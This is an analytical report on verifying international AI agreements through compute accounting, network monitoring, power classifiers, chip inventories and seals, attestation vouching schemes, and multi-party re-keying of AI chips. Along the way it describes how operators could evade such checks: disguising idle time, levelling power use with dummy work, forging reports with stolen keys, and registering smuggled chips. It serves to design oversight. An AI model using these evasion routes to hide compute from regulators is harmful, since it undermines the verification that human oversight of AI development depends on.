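On 10,000 H100s, the declared work would take 29 days and the actual work 43, so an honest operator would appear to be hiding two weeks of computing. A dishonest operator could use those two weeks for a secret run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and blame recomputation. The verifier could distinguish the two cases by timing a sample of the declared code on the same kind of hardware. If the sample ran much faster than the operator claimed, the operator would have to account for the remaining time.

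An operator can also claim that its chips were idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that accounting works if the verifier knows the number of chips and the operator claims to have used them almost continuously. A claim of idle time would need separate evidence, such as electricity records showing that the chips drew little power.

In many data centres, most of the time to be accounted for would be inference. The verifier could sample it in a similar way:

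1. The operator publishes regular hashes of its log, which contains each request, the answer, the model and the settings.
2. The verifier picks random entries after publication and asks for their contents.
3. It loads the declared model and checks whether that model would plausibly have produced the recorded answer.

Checking an answer takes much less time than producing it. A language model writes one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. For each token, the verifier checks whether the declared model would have been likely to produce it. If the operator had used a smaller model and used the saved time for training, many of the tokens would be unlikely under the declared model.

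Rounding affects these checks too, and language models usually generate words partly at random. The verifier therefore needs the random settings from the log or has to judge whether a long series of word choices is plausible. An operator might also fill the log with thousands of copies of one answer, which would take almost no computing, so the verifier has to look for duplicates. Customers may object to anyone reading their requests, even in a small sample.

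Repetition cannot show whether the operator later trained a model on the answers. But that training also takes chip time, which should appear in the accounts.

### What network traffic reveals

Large training runs need many servers to exchange data constantly. A verifier could install taps, devices that copy or measure the traffic on a cable, without changing the chips. Even if the operator encrypted the traffic, the taps would show its volume and timing.

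Training can require sending far more data than inference. Suppose several groups of servers train a 70-billion-parameter model together, and each group has to send one 16-bit number per parameter after every training step. Each group would send 140 gigabytes per step, which would take about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The same connection could carry tens of thousands of ordinary written answers every second.

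A regulator could limit the connections between servers, because a large training run depends on connecting many of them. A single server with eight H100s would need almost ten years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Inspectors could check that the operator had removed the fast cables or replaced them with slow ones. Some large models need more than one server for inference, so the regulator would have to allow small connected groups. Training methods that exchange data less often would also weaken the limit.

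It is harder to work out from traffic exactly what a cluster is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns against assuming that the data entering a cluster is its training data and the data leaving it is the trained model. The operator could hide the training data or the model in harmless-looking traffic. A cluster can also generate its own training data, so almost nothing has to enter.

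The verifier could check that the traffic came from a declared algorithm by recording hashes of random portions and later asking the operator to reproduce them by repeating the work. This would combine network monitoring with the sampling described above, and rounding differences would again cause difficulty. Network monitoring for AI agreements is still mainly a proposal, and a regulator would need trials in which the operator tried to evade it.

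### Classifying work from power and activity

A simpler approach uses software that learns to recognise AI training from general measurements. Ansari cites earlier work in which classifiers did this with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset. The measurements included power use and network traffic across a whole cluster, as well as how busy each server's GPU cores were and how fast data moved through its memory.

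The 95% figure comes from operators who were not trying to deceive anyone. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators who disguise training as something else. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers.

Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if prohibited training is rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are prohibited, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. The classifier would flag 95 prohibited jobs and 495 permitted ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. The flags could still help the regulator decide where to send inspectors or which jobs to repeat, but they would be poor grounds for a penalty.

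The measurements also have to come from a source the operator cannot alter, but server-level data usually comes from the operator's own software. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, hardware types, power and network use for billing, and Ansari rates these records as the most readily available source. They work well when a cloud company checks a customer, but poorly when the company itself is under suspicion, and they do not cover organisations that own their chips.

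Electricity use is harder to hide, because a utility or an inspector can measure it outside the building. Epoch AI lists the H100's maximum power as 700 watts and estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much as the chips inside it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 14 megawatts. That much power would stand out at an office building or a small factory, but it is only 1.4% of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses.

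Power readings can confirm that chips said to be idle are idle. They show much less about what busy chips are doing, since climate models and financial simulations, like AI training, draw steady power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training. An operator could also hide a secret job by running pointless calculations at other times to keep its power use level.

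### Inspections, inventories and seals

An inspector can count chips without trusting any of their keys. This is less daunting than the number of chips suggests because AI computing is concentrated in a few places. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, the 96 large data centres on Epoch AI's list had a combined 15.8 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. The two largest sites together had 2.1 million.

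Small sites are harder to cover. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would fit in a building far too small to appear among the world's largest data centres.

A regulator needs a list of every chip and its registered location to find out whether any are missing. Public estimates are too rough for this. Nvidia has disclosed sales of 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million. The gap of 300,000 is enough for 30 clusters of 10,000 chips, so the regulator would need serial numbers and delivery records from Nvidia and its resellers.

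With a complete list of chips, inspectors can detect secret diversion by checking a small random sample. Suppose 10,000 of 4.3 million registered chips have gone to a secret site. Inspectors who tried to find 1,300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. But if owners had also scrapped or lost 2% of all chips without reporting it, about 26 of the 1,300 would be missing for innocent reasons, and the three or so from the secret site would not stand out. Owners would therefore have to report every disposal, preferably with evidence that they had destroyed the chip.

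The visits should be unannounced, and inspectors should go to several sites on the same day so that an operator cannot move the same chips from one site to the next.

An inspector also has to know that the object in the rack is a real H100. A serial number on a label is easy to copy, and a small computer with a stolen identity key could sign a reply. The inspector can add a speed test by giving the device a new calculation that an H100 can finish in a few seconds and a cheaper chip cannot. The device would have to be off the network during the test so that another machine could not do the work. Passing shows that hardware with an H100's speed is present, although it might be a different H100 from the one on the list.

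Inspectors could detect tampering between visits by putting tamper-evident seals on server cases, blocked network ports or containers of unused chips. A broken seal would show that somebody had opened the equipment. The 2025 attack on Intel's attestation keys required a device between the processor's memory modules and their slots, so a seal on the case could have exposed it. A seal would not help if the operator had copied the key before the first inspection or could extract it through software, as researchers did with AMD's Milan processors.

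Servers need repairs, so technicians would often have a legitimate reason to break a seal. An inspector would have to attend the repair or examine the machine afterwards. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear sites does, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. That standard seems achievable for a few hundred sites, but seals for AI servers are still only proposals.

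### Who can vouch for the building?

One compromise is to keep using attestation but require a second signature from someone who knows where the machine is. Measuring signal delays to locate the machine would not be a substitute, because that check depends on the same chip key that the verifier no longer trusts.

Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, lets an organisation vouch for the processors it manages. The organisation first validates a processor's certificate from Intel, AMD or Arm and reads the permanent identifier in it. It then signs that identifier with its own key and publishes the result. When a verifier receives an attestation report, it checks that the organisation has signed for the processor in the report.

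This makes many stolen keys useless. If a thief extracts a key from a machine at home and uses it to forge a report, the vendor's certificate still ties that key to the thief's processor, which is not on the organisation's list.

Sakurai measured each operation at least 200 times. The extra check added about 5 milliseconds on both types of Intel system tested. AMD's chips were also compatible, but Sakurai could test Arm's version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. The tests did not cover GPUs, but an organisation could sign an H100's public identity key in the same way.

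*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links a confidential virtual machine to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records how a computer started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. As the virtual machine starts, the Intel processor and the TPM both record measurements of its software. A program inside the virtual machine collects the two signed records, and the verifier checks that they match. An operator that combined a report from its own machine with one from a TPM in a reputable data centre should fail this check.

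Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Intel servers in Google's cloud and gave a mathematical proof that it resists such combinations. AMD's processors do not currently record enough measurements after start-up to support the system. The TPM also slows checks. Sakurai cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one.

The design assumes that the data centre is a neutral third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That assumption is reasonable when a small company rents servers from Google, but not when the data centre's owner is the party under suspicion.

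Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that jointly maintains a signed list of processors and their locations. Members can witness a machine in person or attach radio tags that reveal tampering, and they vote by majority to add it to the list. Sakurai considers this more costly than a certificate from one organisation. The added protection is useful for a treaty between rivals, because no member can approve a machine alone.

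| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages it | The processor vendor and the organisation |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel and the owner |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud provider, through a certified TPM | Intel, the provider and the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of the members | The processor vendor and most of the members |

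A treaty body could send its own inspectors to vouch for machines and then seal them, so the verifier would not have to take the operator's word for where a machine was. But if the operator had already copied a listed machine's key, it could still forge that machine's reports from anywhere. Vouching for a building protects the verifier only from keys stolen elsewhere, so the building also needs good physical security to protect the keys inside.

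### How the methods compare

| Method | What it shows about the algorithm | Access the verifier needs | Does it reveal undeclared chips? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating training segments | That the declared code and data produce the recorded results | Code, data, saved states and trusted computers | No | Working methods for training in general, with no trial against a hostile large developer |
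| Repeating inference | Which model probably produced the sampled answers | Logs, model weights and trusted computers | No | A proposal for compute accounting |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared work leaves room for something else | Chip numbers, full work records and samples | No, but it can reveal undeclared work on declared chips | A proposal |
| Network monitoring | Whether servers communicate as they would in a large training run | Taps or limits on cables | Only if they use a monitored network | Mainly a proposal |
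| Power and activity classifiers | Whether work resembles training | Meters or server data | Power or heat can reveal an undeclared site | 95% accuracy with cooperative operators |
| Inspections and seals | Almost nothing without other checks | Entry to buildings and sales records | Yes, if registered chips are missing or inspectors find the site | A proposal for AI chips, with a precedent in nuclear inspections |
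| Vouching for premises | Nothing beyond the attestation report | A trusted organisation or witness at the site | No | Prototypes on processors |

Only sales records, inspections and signs visible from outside can reveal an undeclared site. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre, although the image would not show whether its computers were training AI. The 14-megawatt cluster could also share a building with an ordinary data centre, which would explain the heat. A verifier would then have to notice that 10,000 registered chips were not where they should be. That check would miss chips that were never registered, including those that smugglers bought through shell companies.

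## Should future AI chips be re-keyable, and who should hold that power?

Designers of future AI chips could make every key replaceable, so that a vendor could repair a leak without replacing the hardware. Otherwise, a stolen signing key remains useful for as long as verifiers trust the chip. But anyone who can replace the key, or who steals the credentials for doing so, controls which reports verifiers accept as the chip's. A dishonest vendor, for example, could certify a key held on an ordinary computer and use it to forge reports from a chip in another country.

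Anyone who can replace the public key that a chip uses to check firmware can choose what the chip runs, and could make it report false measurements or stop working. AMD and Google already renew keys on devices in use. Most of their customers trust them to do so, but a government has less reason to trust a vendor based in a rival country.

One proposal for future chips would let a group of parties change the rules, and their own keys, after the chips are sold, while another would build the keys permanently into the silicon.

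### Rules that several parties can change

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are rules that a secure processor attached to an AI chip would check or enforce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) credits the original idea to David Dalrymple. He imagined chips that, without reporting to any authority, would enforce rules agreed by many countries. The rules would also limit what later rules could do, so nobody could use an update to make the chips spy on their owners.

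That limit would have removed much of the worry about who controls updates. But the same report concludes that important parts of the vision are probably infeasible in early versions, for technical and political reasons. One difficulty is writing a precise technical rule that stops future rules from disadvantaging particular states (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

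*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more modest design with two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. In one version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. Each processor attaches its record of operations to the data it sends, so the final record covers every chip that contributed to a model, which an H100's attestation report cannot do.

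The parties who can change the rules are called approvers. An update would work as follows:

1. When the factory assembles the device, it stores the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor.
2. The approvers examine a proposed update, and those who agree sign its hash.
3. The guarantee processor hashes the update it receives and checks the signatures. It ignores signatures from anyone not on its list, and counts each approver only once.
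4. If at least *k* of the *n* approvers have signed, the processor accepts the update.

An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures needed, so the group can replace an approver's stolen key. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for a complete firmware change than for adjusting a number within an agreed range. The signature check alone would accept an old update that the approvers once signed, so the processor also needs rollback protection.

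The operator still decides whether to install an update. That is acceptable if the chip only attests to its work, because its certificates show which rules it follows. To force an update, the approvers can issue temporary licences that require a minimum version. If each licence lasts three months, an operator can delay a new rule by up to three months.

This process replaces the rules and the approvers' keys, but it does not fix a leak of the secret key that the device uses to sign its own certificates.

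### Public keys built into the silicon

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits called security blocks across an AI chip. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. As with Petrie's firmware licence for the H100, use reduces the allowance, and the block stops working when it reaches zero.

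To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leave little room for defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. But blocks ten times as large would still take up only about 5% of the chip.

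The blocks in Petrie's design check licences with public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern. Petrie chose this over keys that the factory writes after manufacture, because somebody could write the wrong keys by accident or on purpose. He describes no way to replace the keys later, and nobody can change mask ROM in a finished chip.

A thief who copied the authoriser's secret key could license every chip with the matching public key, and nobody could make those chips reject the thief's licences. Petrie's remedies all have to be in place before the theft. They include keeping the secret key in secure hardware, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Each new batch key would require a change to the circuit pattern, so the batches would probably be large.

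Losing the secret key would be just as serious. If somebody destroyed every copy, the chips would permanently stop working once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

The group of signatories can change even if the public key is fixed. Cryptographers can split one secret key into shares so that, for example, any three of five holders can sign together. If a thief steals one share, the holders can create a new set of shares for the same key and destroy the old ones. This makes the stolen share useless without any change to the chip, but it works only if the thief has too few shares to sign.

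The main version of Petrie's design stores no secret on the chip, so an operator has nothing to copy. But its licence requests use a random number, which doesn't show which chip produced it. A licensed data centre could request licences for smuggled chips by claiming that their numbers came from its own chips. The authoriser could catch this by comparing the number of requests with the number of registered chips. Petrie also describes a block that puts a permanent identifier and a counter in its request instead of a random number. A licence for that request works only on that block, so the authoriser can refuse to license a chip it knows is missing.

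### Who should hold the keys?

The choice of who can replace a chip's keys depends partly on who might want to cheat.

| Who can replace the keys | Main advantage | Main danger | What a thief with the credentials could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | It knows the chip and can act quickly | Its government could order it to misuse the power | Vouch for fake chips, or change any chip the thief can reach |
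| The owner | No outsider can use the keys to shut the chip down | The owner may be the party under suspicion | Affect only that owner's chips |
| One government | It can act quickly and answers to its own courts | Other countries would depend on it | Use the government's power over every chip |
| Several parties signing together | No party can act alone | They may act slowly or fail to agree | Nothing alone, until the thief has enough keys |

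Letting owners re-key their chips suits a company that wants to protect its own servers, but it would defeat a scheme for checking that company. Giving one government control over re-keying could work within its borders, where operators already have to obey its laws. A treaty between rivals would need shared control, because neither side would let the other decide which chips to trust.

Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Counting signatures takes only a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide who should sign, how they should protect their keys, and what should happen if one of them doesn't respond.

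Shared control protects the chips only if the signatories also understand what they are signing. If a vendor writes closed firmware and five governments sign it without examining the code, the vendor still controls the chip. To check what it signs, each government would need the source code and a reproducible build.

### An example with five signatories

The United States, China, the European Union, India and a group of smaller states could each hold one key, and a chip would accept an update signed with any three of the five.

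A thief who copies India's key still needs two more signatures to approve an update. The other four signatories can approve an update that replaces India's old public key with a new one, but each chip accepts the old key until it installs that update. Before then, two dishonest signatories who obtained the copied key could approve their own update for that chip without the other three. The verifier should therefore set a deadline for installing the replacement.

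A thief who copies three keys can approve any update, including one that removes all the original signatories. The signatories still have their own keys, so they can approve an update that removes the stolen ones. But each chip would follow whichever update it installed first, and a dishonest operator would install the thief's first, after which nobody could repair that chip remotely.

A verifier might still be able to identify the chips that installed the thief's update. On a chip with DICE-style keys, the thief's firmware would produce a different signing key than the approved firmware would.

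Three governments acting together would have the same power as this thief. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a coalition could slow the chips or models that a particular country uses. They therefore expect major states to demand a veto, and their basic design requires every approver to sign any new rule.

A deadlock occurs when three of the five refuse to sign, because an update needs three signatures and only two remain. Blocking an update therefore takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, not *n* − *k* as Aarne and Petrie write. If only *n* − *k* (two) refuse, the other three can still approve it.

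| Signatures required out of five | Stolen keys needed to approve an update | Refusals needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but deadlock easier. A lost key has the same effect as a refusal until the others replace it.

Sharing control can reduce the risk of theft. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen during a chip's life, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least three of the five keys is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. But the thefts would not be independent if all five signatories used the same model of secure hardware and it had a flaw.

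If the current rules do not expire, a deadlock leaves the chips running under them. Aarne and Petrie want each update to expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody can avoid new rules by keeping old firmware, but a deadlock could then shut down every chip.

To prevent this, they suggest letting a majority extend the current rules even when a new rule needs every signature. In the example, one country could block a new rule, but any three could keep the chips running. If fewer signatures were enough for an extension, a country might publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly helping to extend the old one for its own chips. The verifier could check which version each chip was running, but the country might claim that some of its chips had gone missing.

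### Back doors, lost sales and the fear of being shut out

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of back doors that would allow remote control of the H20, the slower chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected kill switches, comparing them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for access to encrypted phone calls.

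The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and nothing in the H100's public record suggests that Nvidia can shut it down remotely. But outsiders cannot fully confirm Nvidia's denial because much of the firmware is closed. If Nvidia could replace the keys in future chips on its own, it would have a documented power of the kind that worries Chinese officials.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could build trust by designing the guarantee processor together, publishing the design, and taking finished devices apart to look for changes. If inspectors examined one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one from a group of 1,000 compromised devices. Each side could also supply its own processor, and the device would work only if both processors gave the same result. This would stop either side from secretly approving forbidden work, but either could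 shut down the other's chips by making its processor disagree.

Vendors also risk losing foreign customers, who may prefer a slower domestic chip to one that another government can disable. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules encourage the rival country to develop its own chips. Extra hardware adds costs too. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a price increase of 1–2% would normally be a significant burden, although companies might tolerate 5% to satisfy regulations. A design mistake could cost the vendor far more if it stopped chips that customers were using legitimately.

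Operators worry about being shut out through no fault of their own. A political dispute could delay a licence, or an attacker could cut the connection to the licensing service. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or on a physical storage device. Aarne and Petrie consider a permanent set of basic rights, under which a small cluster could always run any program. This would reassure operators, but nobody could force them to fix a security flaw in that part of the firmware.

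A simpler protection is to separate the power to replace a signing key from the power to stop a chip. If an attestation key expires or the signatories cannot agree on a new one, the verifier stops accepting the chip's reports, but the chip keeps working. A mistake or a stolen credential therefore cannot turn off a data centre. The operator might still lose contracts or export approvals, so the separation does not remove all the pressure.

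None of these designs could help soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to leading chips. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the new chips would replace the old ones between 2030 and 2034. The wait would be longer if growth in computing slowed, because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

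Adding the guarantee processor to existing servers could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card could be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. Supporters have been too optimistic before, though. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG as needing research and development.

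### Why revealing tampering may be enough

The 2024 memo set a very demanding standard for physical security, under which nobody, however sophisticated, should be able to bypass the rules without permanently disabling the chip. If engineers could meet this standard, a treaty would not need chip registries or inspections.

By 2025, Petrie and Aarne had adopted a lower standard for some purposes. They argue that a verifier who only wants to know how a chip was used needs only tamper-evidence, meaning that an attack leaves signs an inspector can find. A chip that must enforce rules against its owner's wishes needs more, because the owner may not care about being caught. It has to detect an attack and disable itself before the attack succeeds, for example by releasing a damaging voltage or igniting a small charge on its surface.

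Self-disabling hardware is difficult to build around an AI chip. The sensors need a battery to keep working when somebody unplugs the device, and the enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat. A false alarm could destroy an expensive chip. Petrie and Aarne also think a government could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

Tamper-evidence is more realistic because a developer needs thousands of chips for a large secret training run. Ansari notes that attacks requiring someone to edit or probe each chip do not scale well, even for a government. Suppose an operator has altered 500 of its 10,000 chips. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random and have a 60% chance of detecting the alteration in each altered chip they examine, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

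This approach works less well when an attacker needs only one chip. If an operator alters one chip in 10,000, the same inspection has only a 0.6% chance of finding it. Aarne and Petrie point out that extracting a powerful model from protected hardware might require breaking into only one device. This is another reason not to share signing keys between chips. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory could also affect thousands of chips without leaving signs of later tampering.

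Detection also has to come early enough for other countries to respond. Aarne and Petrie model two states that can keep an AI agreement or break it and race for an advantage. Keeping the agreement is the better choice for each state if:

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

Here *W* is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 74%. Early detection keeps *p* closer to 50% because the other state can respond before it falls far behind. But if *W* is 2 and *d* is still 10%, *p* has to be below 56%. The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, and a state that feared losing less would be more tempted to break the agreement.

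Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If one state secretly found a way around the enforcement, the other state's chips would still be restricted, and the cheating state could refuse to sign an update that released them.

The case for re-keying is stronger when verifiers rely on tamper-evidence rather than tamper-proofing. These verifiers expect some attacks to succeed and need a way to restore trust afterwards. The designer of a supposedly tamper-proof chip might see no reason to make its key replaceable, because the key should never leak. Repairs also create a need for re-keying. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure whose physical properties produce the chip's secret key, so opening it destroys the key, even if an honest technician is only replacing a part.

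Inspections also make re-keying safer, because an inspector can be present when a chip gets its new key. The chip could generate a new secret and store it in spare fuses or rewritable memory, and the inspector could read the matching public key directly from the hardware. Verifiers would accept the new key only if the vendor and inspectors from both sides had signed its certificate. Nobody would need the power to re-key chips remotely, and a thief who stole only the vendor's credentials could not certify a fake chip. The inspector would have to check the hardware for alterations first, since a hidden probe could copy the new secret too.

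If a flaw affected a whole generation of chips, inspectors would need time to re-key them in person. At 200 chips a day per inspector, a team of ten would need 50 working days for 100,000 chips, much less than the 20 months that replacing them took in the earlier example. But the vendor would have to fix the flaw first. If the flaw was in the boot ROM, operators could extract the new keys as soon as the inspectors left.
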